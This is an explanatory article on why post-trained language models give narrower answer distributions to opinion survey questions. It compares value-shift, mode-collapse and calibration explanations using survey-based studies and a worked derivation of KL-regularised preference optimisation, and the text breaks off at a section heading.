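# Why language models give narrower answers to opinion questions after post-training: value shift, mode collapse or lost calibration

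## How answer distributions are read from a model, and how they narrow after post-training

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is (a token is a word or a fragment of one). To build an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers first train a model to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate written examples of good replies; preference optimisation, where it learns to favour the replies that raters prefer; and reinforcement learning, where a reward makes some outputs more probable and others less.

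On opinion questions that divide people, a base model usually spreads its probability over several answers, while its post-trained successor often puts nearly all of it on one. A neutral term for this change is narrowing. It worries social scientists who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, because real populations disagree. People who study the values of AI systems want to know whether putting 97 per cent of the probability on one answer reflects something like a conviction or has a more mundane explanation. Much of the dispute depends on how researchers measure the spread.

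### From four letters to an answer distribution

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether they are very, somewhat, not too or not at all enthusiastic about driverless vehicles. To put the question to a model, a researcher writes it out, lists the four answers as A to D, and ends the text where a letter should follow. The researcher then reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token.

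Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model assigns probabilities of 0.06 to A, 0.24 to B, 0.18 to C and 0.12 to D. These sum to 0.60, and the other 0.40 goes to tokens that do not answer the question, such as a line break or the first word of a sentence. Dividing each of the four probabilities by 0.60 makes them sum to one and gives the model's answer distribution for that question, which is 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. After post-training, the distribution might be 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. B is still the most probable answer, but the other three now total only 0.03.

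This way of reading a model goes back to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Within months, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) treated it as the de facto standard. The final four numbers don't show some of the choices behind them, such as how much probability the rescaling discards. Santurkar and colleagues found that each model put at least 30 per cent of its probability on the answer letters on average, and that models trained on human feedback put notably more there. A base model's distribution can therefore use a smaller share of its probability than an assistant's does.

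Pew's questions usually allow people to decline to answer. Santurkar and colleagues removed refusals from the distribution and counted them separately, because "refused" has no place on a scale from "very" to "not at all". The share removed was 13.7 per cent for OpenAI's base model davinci, 2.0 per cent for its later assistant model text-davinci-003 and 1.5 per cent for people. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens, and AI21 Labs' only 10, so an answer's letter could be missing from the list. The researchers then gave that letter the highest probability it could have had. When a model is nearly certain of one answer, this adjustment makes the distribution look slightly wider, so it cannot have produced the narrowing.

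Other researchers ask the model the same question many times and count the answers instead of reading the letter probabilities. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, did not show the model the answer options. The model replied in free text, as if to an interviewer, and a second model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, concluded that the field had no standard practice yet. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different amounts of narrowing because they collected its answers differently.

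### Entropy and temperature

The usual measure of spread is entropy. For answers with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ it is

H = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ),

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely, which for four answers means 2 bits. The invented base model above, at 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, has an entropy of 1.85 bits. Its post-trained version has 0.24.

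Because the maximum entropy depends on the number of answers, many papers divide by it. The two figures then become 0.92 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means a uniform spread. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) subtracts that ratio from one and calls the result answer confidence, so the same two models would score 0.08 and 0.88. These measures are all rescalings of entropy, and none of them shows which answer leads. A model with 0.97 on "very enthusiastic" has the same entropy as a model with 0.97 on "not at all enthusiastic". A fall in entropy after post-training therefore shows that the distribution narrowed, but not which answer it narrowed toward.

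Measured entropy also depends on where in a conversation it is measured. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the per-token entropy of five instruction-tuned models on their own conversations and found that it was much lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. Entropy was highest on ordinary web text. The low entropy depends largely on the chat format and on the model being in the assistant's role. A researcher who gives a post-trained model a bare survey question, without chat formatting, may therefore find less narrowing than one who puts the question in a user's message.

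Temperature, written T, is a setting that sharpens or flattens a distribution. Dividing the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) applies the second form to survey answers. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Other values change the base model's distribution above as follows.

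| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.946 | 0.053 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.325 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 1.96 |

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) describes how the probability of the most likely option approaches 1 as T approaches zero, and how all options approach equal probability as T grows without limit. Temperature never changes the order of the answers, so B comes first and A last in every row of the table. The row for 0.1 looks much like a post-trained model, which is one reason people suspect that narrowing may be less interesting than it seems.

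### The 2023 study

Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions language models reflect. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys on subjects from guns to automation. They used the answers of the thousands of people who responded to each survey to compute a human answer distribution for every question, both for the United States as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. They then read the answer distributions of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared them with the human ones.

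Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. By this score, each of the 60 groups was more similar to the population as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models differed from the population about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

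The models trained on human feedback were generally further from people's answers than the base models were. Text-davinci-003, the most recent of them, typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. People's answers vary more than that, even within groups that share a strong common view. Democrats, for example, disagree among themselves about guns.

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Fall |
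|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.057 |

Similarity fell for every group, as we would expect from narrowing alone, because each group's answers vary and a model that gives only one answer will fit all of them badly. But the fall was about twice as large for very conservative respondents as for liberals. Davinci had been almost equally close to both, while text-davinci-003 was clearly closer to liberals. Similarly, davinci was closest to people earning less than $30,000 a year, and text-davinci-003 was closest to people earning $100,000 or more. The results therefore include both narrowing and a shift, which we can't distinguish using the study's main scores.

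The pattern held when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, so the order of the options does not explain it. The fall was larger for every group, at 0.153 for the very conservative, 0.113 for moderates and 0.074 for liberals, but was still smallest on the liberal side. Instructions did not help much either. On 500 contentious questions, the researchers tried three ways of telling the models which group to answer for and kept the one that worked best. Text-davinci-003 then scored 0.748 for conservatives and 0.773 for liberals, while davinci scored 0.845 and 0.828.

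These results can't safely be read as before and after post-training, because davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, is not confirmed as the starting point for text-davinci-003. According to the study's list of models, text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on a different model, code-davinci-002. That model was not among the nine in the study. Some of the difference between the two columns may therefore come from different text in the first stage of training rather than from post-training.

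AI21 Labs offers something closer to one, because the list describes its j1-grande-v2-beta as an instruction-tuned version of j1-grande. (Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may itself have had some instruction tuning.) The changes between the two models are tiny. With the answers in Pew's order, similarity fell by 0.027 for the very conservative and rose by 0.002 for liberals, which looks like a much weaker version of the OpenAI result. With the answers shuffled, it rose by 0.002 for the very conservative and fell by 0.008 for liberals. Because the direction of the changes depends on the order of the answers, they are poor evidence of a political shift. The comparison suggests that the effects of post-training depend heavily on who does it and how.

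OpenAI's assistant models most resembled groups that were liberal, well educated and well paid. These groups roughly match the workers whose judgements OpenAI reported using in an earlier published experiment, which might explain the shift. Santurkar and colleagues do not claim a causal link, because neither the workers nor the data behind the commercial models are public. The shift also varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

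### The test against sharpened human opinions

Santurkar and colleagues saw that text-davinci-003 could score low because its answers matched no group's views, or because they matched the most common answer of some real group and left out everybody in that group who disagreed. To find out which, they applied a temperature of 0.001 to each political group's answer distribution, which gives almost all the probability to the group's most common answer. If a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, this temperature raises the 4:3 ratio between its two leading answers to the thousandth power, or roughly 10¹²⁵ to 1. The exact temperature mattered little to the results. They then compared every model with both the real and the sharpened version of each group on contentious topics.

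Unlike the other eight models, text-davinci-003 gave answers that seemed to converge on the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99 per cent, higher than any real group of Democrats would give him. Santurkar and colleagues called the result close to a caricature of Democrats. They noted that the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if judged only by its most likely answers.

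This is a good test of the study's question. It rules out the idea that the model's answers were simply far from everyone's, and it shows that a single similarity score can hide a close match on the leading answers. It is less useful for explaining why the model's answers changed after post-training. Post-training may have moved the model towards liberal answers, or it may have raised whichever answer already led in the starting model to near certainty. Deciding between these explanations would require sharpening the starting model's answer distributions in the same way and comparing them with the post-trained model's, but the study sharpened only the human distributions.

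Models from 2025 and 2026 still give narrower answers after post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions. Across the three pairs, the post-trained model's replies were far more like one another, and further from the human distribution, even at a temperature of 1.5. Recent models' answers are also narrower than people's. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), which tested models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, found that answers on a five-option scale had a mean entropy of 1.24 bits when the models were given no persona, compared with 2.20 bits for real respondents.

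Researchers have explained this narrowing in three ways. It may be a value shift, in which post-training changes which answers the model favours, and the change depends on the content of the questions and holds across wordings and settings. It may be mode collapse, in which training concentrates the output on one or a few options whether or not the question involves values, so that answers to a request for a random number would narrow too. Or the model may have lost its calibration, so that a probability of 0.97 no longer matches the share of people who choose that answer or, on a question of fact, how often the model is right.

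## The view that the model has adopted values

According to the value-shift reading, a model that puts 0.97 of its probability on one answer has a view, just as a person can, and a narrow answer distribution is what having a view looks like. Someone asked twice, a fortnight apart, whether she favours the death penalty will probably give the same answer both times, and nobody would conclude that something had gone wrong with her. On this reading, the base model is the strange one, since hardly any single person answers as variably as it does.

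### One respondent and a population

A survey distribution describes a group, so if 40 per cent of a sample choose B, it doesn't follow that each member is 40 per cent likely to choose B. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults in the United States 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and repeated the questions two weeks later. The participants gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. The correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.76 on questions with ordered options and 0.88 on yes/no questions.

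Two different participants would agree much less often. Always guessing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time. Two people picked at random cannot agree more often than that on average, because their chance of agreeing is the sum of the squared shares of the answers, which is never larger than the largest share. People therefore agree with themselves at least 20 percentage points more often than with each other. The gap will vary with the question. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, studied 96 attitude questions in surveys that interviewed the same people three times, and linked the reliability of the answers to features of the questions.

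A base model learned from a vast number of writers, and a bare survey question gives it little information about which of them is answering, so we can think of its answer distribution as a mixture:

P(answer) = Σ P(writer) × P(answer | writer).

Suppose that every writer puts a probability of 0.97 on a favourite answer and 0.01 on each of the other three, and that 10, 40, 30 and 20 per cent of writers favour A, B, C and D. The mixture is then about 0.11, 0.39, 0.30 and 0.20, almost exactly the invented base model from the previous section. Its entropy is 1.86 bits, while each writer's is 0.24. The other 1.62 bits come from uncertainty about who is writing. Post-training removes that uncertainty because the model now answers as one character, the assistant, so entropy can fall from 1.86 bits to 0.24 without any writer becoming more certain.

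*From Simulation to Enaction* reports low entropy in the assistant's turns, which fits this account. If the account is right, the low entropy is not a defect, because the model is answering as one respondent, and it is a mistake to treat its answers as a sample of a country's opinions.

A post-trained model can also produce other people's answers, given enough information about them. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a participant's demographic details, it matched 60.4 per cent of that person's answers, barely better than guessing the most common answer. When they added a two-hour interview and other survey answers, it matched 72.8 per cent. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones, but the model could still infer how people who think differently would answer, despite the assistant's narrow default.

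Compared with human respondents, though, an assistant can be unusually repetitive. A model that gives four options probabilities of 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the same answer twice in 94 per cent of repeated trials. For text-davinci-003, whose answers were narrower still, the figure would typically be more than 98 per cent. Some of this difference is expected because people misread questions, choose carelessly and change their minds within a fortnight, whereas the model receives identical text each time. The retest figure suggests that a narrow distribution is normal for an individual, but it is weaker support for one as narrow as text-davinci-003's.

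### What developers say they want

Developers intend some of this narrowing. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document about the character and values it wants them to have. In its announcement, Anthropic called the constitution a crucial part of training.

For example, many people think it is fine to tell a friend that you love a present you dislike, but Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies like this. If a survey asked whether such lies are acceptable and Claude put nearly all its probability on "no", training would have done what Anthropic wanted, and it would have failed if Claude's answers had matched the spread of public opinion instead.

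On politics, however, Anthropic wants Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed", to give balanced information, and by default to keep personal opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself, as most professionals do when dealing with the public. One reason is that Claude talks to a very large number of people at once and could make their views more alike, a concern that doesn't apply to an ordinary survey respondent. Balance is also only a default, so a business that uses Claude for debate practice can ask for one-sided arguments.

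The constitution therefore gives a reason to expect narrow answers about white lies, but not about abortion. A multiple-choice survey can hide this difference because it may not give a model that has learned not to take sides an option to decline. Once the researcher drops refusals and rescales the remaining answers, the result can look like a firm opinion, even if the developer never wanted one and the model would not volunteer it in conversation.

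A stated intention is also poor evidence of what training achieved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about as even-handed as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automated test used thousands of prompts on hundreds of political stances. Anthropic built and ran the test itself, though it also released it for others to use. Even a reliable result would show how models handle political requests, not how they distribute probability over survey answers.

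### When stances appear during training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of models throughout post-training and asked each copy for its stances. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy wrote five free-text replies to each question at a temperature of 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

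The researchers calculated a mean stance probability for each topic, such as 0.2 support, 0.7 neutral and 0.1 oppose, by averaging the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the three labels over the five replies to each question and then over the 50 questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92 per cent of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 25,000 replies and chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93 per cent of them.

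Free-text answers avoid any bias towards particular answer letters, but the averaging hides the spread on individual questions. Mean support of 0.9 could come from a model that leans towards support on all 50 questions, or from one that gives only supportive answers on 45 and only opposing answers on the other five. The study therefore shows the direction of a model's stances and how far training moves them, but it does not measure narrowing directly.

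Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They applied supervised fine-tuning to each model using one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and replies that text-davinci-003 wrote. Neither dataset exists mainly to teach values.

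The two datasets produced different stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's mean neutral probability by 0.38, and the probability neared its peak after only 9 per cent of the training steps. Alpaca raised the same model's neutral probability by 0.01 and its support by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, in which 72.3 per cent of the WildChat examples that resembled the test questions were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

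It is less clear that either dataset taught the models a view about immigration. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers sampled, 62 per cent were refusals and only 38 per cent gave a balanced answer. Alpaca's examples leaned towards support on topics including abortion, the death penalty and religion, a combination that doesn't match a familiar political outlook. Bhatia and colleagues connect this with a known tendency towards agreeable replies in synthetic training data. A model could simply learn to refuse or to agree, and either habit would change its measured stance on immigration.

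### Whether preference optimisation changes the stances

The researchers then applied three preference optimisation methods to the fine-tuned models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model on raters' choices, then adjusts the language model to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model, and measures both changes against the starting model. SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO, drops the comparison with the starting model and largely stops widening the gap between the replies once the preferred one leads by a set margin. All three methods start from the fine-tuned model, although the paper's description of PPO calls it a base model.

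After training on two widely used preference datasets, the stances stayed fairly close to what they had been after fine-tuning. With one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, no mean stance probability on abortion or immigration changed by more than 0.18. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, so the paper's description, "minimal to no value drift", is slightly too strong. The stances probably changed little because the preferred and rejected replies usually took much the same stance and differed in tone, length or style, so they contained little information about which stance to prefer.

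To test that explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the stances did differ. For each of 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one reply that supported a position and one that opposed it. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models twice, once with the supporting replies as the preferred ones and once with the opposing replies.

PPO hardly moved the smaller Llama model after WildChat fine-tuning. On immigration, its mean support changed by 0.00 when the supporting replies were preferred and by −0.02 when the opposing replies were. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for leaving the starting point, and stances did move further when they weakened the penalty. In terms of reward strength β, where a larger β means that training follows the reward more and the starting model less, a larger β produced larger shifts. (The paper uses β for the weight of the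 penalty, which runs the other way. For DPO, its prose says that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the start, but its own formula implies the reverse, so that part of the analysis is hard to use.)

PPO did not preserve the stances from Alpaca nearly as well. When the opposing replies were preferred, mean opposition rose by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on economic and social policy. The paper reports identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models here, so at least one set is probably a mistake. But if either is correct, PPO can undo much of the effect of fine-tuning, and the penalty alone does not explain why the stances from WildChat survived.

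DPO moved the WildChat models much further. The smaller Llama model's mean probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 when the preferred responses supported it, and its mean probability of opposing immigration rose by 0.46 when they opposed it. The paper's text describes the second change as a rise in support, but its full results show support falling by 0.06 in that case. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance that was already likely and moves a model only partway towards one that was unlikely. The results for other topics support this conclusion better for one model than for the other.

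| Topic | Llama-3-3B: rise in support when preferred | Llama-3-3B: rise in opposition when preferred | Qwen3-4B: rise in support when preferred | Qwen3-4B: rise in opposition when preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Climate change action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Economic and social policy | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
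| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

For Qwen3-4B, support rose more than opposition on nine of the 11 topics, often by several times as much. For Llama-3-3B, opposition rose more on six of the 11, and the model's stance on climate change even reversed. Mean support on that topic rose by 0.44 in one run and fell by 0.40 in the other, so it must have started between 0.40 and 0.56. After training towards opposition, support was therefore at most 0.16, and opposition was at least 0.57. Training does not always shift a model's stance only partway.

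SimPO changed the stances less than DPO. On immigration, it raised the Llama model's support by 0.15 when support was preferred, but raised its opposition by only 0.02 when opposition was preferred. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to SimPO's margin, but they also ran DPO at a learning rate 20 times as high as SimPO's or PPO's, so larger training steps may account for some of the difference.

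The best evidence here for the value-shift reading comes from reversing the labels. When the researchers used DPO to train the same model on the same pairs of replies, it moved towards supporting or opposing immigration depending on which replies they had marked as better. If training had only sharpened the stance that was already most likely, both runs would have strengthened the same one. Preference optimisation can therefore teach a model a stance. But the researchers needed artificial data with a stark contrast to produce these effects, and they found little such contrast in ordinary preference data. This makes stances taught by preference optimisation a less obvious explanation of the narrowing in ordinary assistants, and leaves a larger role for supervised fine-tuning.

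### Answers without attitudes

The main objection to the value-shift reading is that a narrow answer may not reflect a stable disposition. Survey researchers have long faced a similar problem with people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review that research in *Position* and apply it to the human ratings behind preference optimisation. In 1964 Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated poorly from one interview to a later one, as though many had no opinion to report. People may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Zaller later argued that people hold many considerations and answer from whichever are prominent at that moment.

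This complicates the comparison with a single respondent. Park and colleagues' participants gave fairly consistent answers when asked again, but after only two weeks, whereas Converse's respondents had months between interviews. Only some people in a survey have a settled view on the question.

Consistent answers over time are good evidence that a person has an attitude, because people without one tend to waver. They are almost no evidence of an attitude in a model that receives the same prompt twice, because the same text passing through the same weights yields essentially the same probabilities either way. A probability of 0.97 on B might come from a view about immigration, but it might also come from a tendency to agree, avoid extreme options or choose the letter B.

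Ghafouri and colleagues list other signs that a preference is genuine. It stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, it predicts what the person does, and it fits with the person's related attitudes. They developed these criteria for human raters, but for a model they are a stricter test than whether it repeats its answer. They also treat preferences as more or less genuine, which seems right for models too, since a model might have a stable disposition about honesty and none about trade tariffs.

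Their experiments also make it harder to say where a model's values would come from. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that inconsistency among raters systematically pushed the results in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A model trained on the original verdicts might very consistently reproduce a judgement that few of the raters firmly held.

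To answer the objection, defenders of the value-shift reading need to show that a question's subject affects which answers gain probability. The shift towards liberal groups that Santurkar and colleagues found may be evidence of this. Defenders also need to show that the model's answers are consistent. A model that supports immigration should do so when the options appear in a different order, when it answers in free text, and when the question is reversed so that agreeing means opposing immigration. The reversed question matters most for a model trained on data like Alpaca's, because it separates support for immigration from a general tendency to agree.

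Finally, the stance should transfer to settings where it wasn't trained, such as practical advice or a related topic. Researchers can test this by training a model on one side of an issue. Bhatia and colleagues' evidence is strongest on direction. They also provide some evidence of consistency, since each stance is an average over 50 different questions, but they did not systematically reverse the questions. Their results provide little evidence about transfer, because the artificial training prompts and the test questions covered the same 11 topics.

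## The view that training has collapsed the distribution whatever its content

On the mode-collapse view, post-training narrows a model's answers whether or not the question calls for an opinion. A probability of 0.97 on one answer about immigration then needs no explanation based on values, because the same training would have produced a similar probability on a question that doesn't involve them. One test is to ask the model questions for which all answers are equally good.

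### Favourite numbers

In 2022, people compared how OpenAI's davinci and the later text-davinci-002 responded when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger preference for 97. The later model also favoured one number when the prompt described the roll of a fair die, which is harder to explain as imitation of people's favourite numbers. Its stock reply to the question of whether bugs are real was that there is no one answer.

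These users called the pattern mode collapse, a term from research on image generators. They first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using a reward based on raters' choices. They later learned that OpenAI had probably trained text-davinci-002 with a different method, which it had described only as similar. If so, this kind of narrowing can happen without reinforcement learning.

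West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran a more controlled comparison. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1 base model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and four post-trained versions of each size. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The others came from Tulu 3, a published training recipe. Tulu-SFT had supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO had preference optimisation, and Tulu-Full had the whole recipe, including reinforcement learning. They asked each model for a random integer "uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)" until they had 1,500 valid answers.

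A uniform choice among the 11 integers would give each about 9 per cent of the answers. The base models were not perfectly even, but they were far closer to uniform than the post-trained models, all of which favoured 7. Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. Measured by χ², the post-trained models were roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base models, or more, with Tulu-SFT the least extreme. The base models' most common answer was also 7, by a much smaller margin, so post-training may have exaggerated an existing preference. Every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

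West and Potts then asked for ten random integers in one reply. The table gives the χ² values for these sequences, where lower means closer to uniform.

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

The three larger Tulu models' sequences look more random than the base models' because they avoid repeating integers. A random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeated integers, and so did the base models' sequences. The post-trained models' sequences most often contained none, which would happen by chance in only about one sequence in 650.

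The sequences complicate the evidence because they show that a post-trained model can vary its numbers when it can see the ones it has already given. When each number is requested separately, the model can't see its earlier answers. A person with no memory of the previous 1,499 requests might also say 7 nearly every time, so a defender of the single-respondent account from the previous section could say that the assistant is behaving like one predictable person. But that doesn't make its preference for 7 a value, and the instruction explicitly asked for a uniform choice.

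The narrowing also makes models worse at games that punish predictability. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their move probabilities and played the best reply to the most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model's win rate was 15 percentage points below its loss rate, and Llama-Instruct's was 50 points below. In a hiding game, where a perfectly random player would finish about 71 points ahead, the base model finished 51 points ahead and Llama-Instruct 38 points behind.

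*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found even stronger concentration. On prompts for which the correct distribution was uniform, the models returned the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. On some of these prompts, the odds of the leading option over its rival were more than a million to one (a gap of more than 14 between their scores on a natural-log scale).

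These results show that post-training can narrow a distribution even when the question doesn't involve values. Opinions may still narrow for a different reason, since a model could have both a collapsed distribution over integers and a learned stance on immigration. The case for a common cause depends on whether ordinary training methods are likely to narrow both kinds of answer.

### How a small preference becomes near certainty

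Preference optimisation has a property that could do this. PPO and DPO both aim for the highest average reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *p*₀(a) be the starting model's probability for answer a, *p*(a) the trained model's probability and *r*(a) the reward. At reward strength β, training tries to maximise

Σ *p*(a) *r*(a) − (1/β) Σ *p*(a) log[*p*(a)/*p*₀(a)].

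The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The starting model may be a base model, but it has usually had supervised fine-tuning already.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to *p*(a) must therefore be the same for every answer:

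*r*(a) − (1/β)(log[*p*(a)/*p*₀(a)] + 1) = constant.

Rearranging this shows that log *p*(a) equals log *p*₀(a) + β*r*(a), plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking exponentials gives

*p*(a) ∝ *p*₀(a) × exp(β*r*(a)).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same result, with a penalty weight τ that corresponds to 1/β here. For any two answers A and B, the constant cancels, which leaves

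log[*p*(A)/*p*(B)] = log[*p*₀(A)/*p*₀(B)] + β[*r*(A) − *r*(B)].

Training therefore raises the log-odds of A over B by β times the difference in their rewards. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a modest difference in reward can greatly change the probabilities.

Suppose that 55 per cent of annotators prefer answer A and 45 per cent prefer B. In most reward models, the difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that an annotator will prefer one to the other, so the reward gap here is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the starting model is evenly split and β is 20, training raises the log-odds of A from 0 to about 4. That is odds of about 55 to 1, so the trained model puts 98 per cent of its probability on A.

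The table shows the trained model's probability for A at other reward strengths, including for a starting model that favours B.

| Reward strength β | Starting model at 50% for A | Starting model at 20% for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 93.3% |

At β = 1, an evenly split model would end up with exactly the annotators' split. At β = 20, it would end up with that split sharpened to a temperature of 1/20. The second result resembles the sharpened human opinions that Santurkar and colleagues compared with text-davinci-003. A model could therefore become a caricature of its annotators even if nearly half of them disagreed with its answer.

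Real training won't produce exactly these figures. It stops after a limited number of steps, its reward model is only an estimate, and the same β sharpens the distribution more when rewards are on a larger scale. Annotators also usually compare whole replies, not the letters of survey options. The example shows that a model can become nearly certain of an answer without near unanimity among annotators, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in any actual assistant.

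### Why the penalty does not keep the answers varied

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but that guarantees very little, because an answer can keep a probability of one in a million and never appear in a sample of 1,500.

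Without any penalty, the average reward is highest when the best answer has all the probability, even if its reward is only 0.001 higher than the next best, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and holds that the penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that common answers earn less. An answer with a slightly higher reward then becomes only slightly more common.

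*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) for a similar conclusion, that reward training with this penalty has a single-peaked target distribution by construction. When two answers have the same reward, the formula preserves the ratio of their probabilities rather than evening it out, so a model that starts out preferring one by nine to one will still prefer it by nine to one afterwards.

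This also fits the small changes in stance that Bhatia and colleagues saw with ordinary preference data, because paired replies that share a stance leave almost no reward gap between stances. Preference optimisation would narrow answers about immigration only if something made one stance score higher, such as the annotators' politics or the way replies with that stance tend to sound.

### Where a collapse ends and a value begins

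In the 55-to-45 example, the annotators prefer A because of what it says. If they had preferred B by the same margin, the model would have given B a probability of 98 per cent. The change therefore depends on the content of the question, as a value shift should. But the annotators were nearly evenly divided, and the model's near certainty comes from β, which would exaggerate a preference about punctuation in the same way.

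In the formula, a single term, β times the reward gap, produces both the direction of the change, which supports calling it a value shift, and its size, which supports calling it mode collapse. The two descriptions therefore don't conflict. The model has learned a real lean from its annotators, but the probability it gives the favoured answer reflects more confidence than most of them had. A probability of 0.98 is thus poor evidence of how strongly anyone wanted the model to favour that answer.

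The cause of the reward gap matters more. If annotators chose A for its position on immigration, the gap should reappear when the question is reworded, and the lean should count as a value in at least a weak sense. If they chose A because it sounded more familiar, training could favour a different position whenever that position had the more familiar wording.

### A taste for the typical

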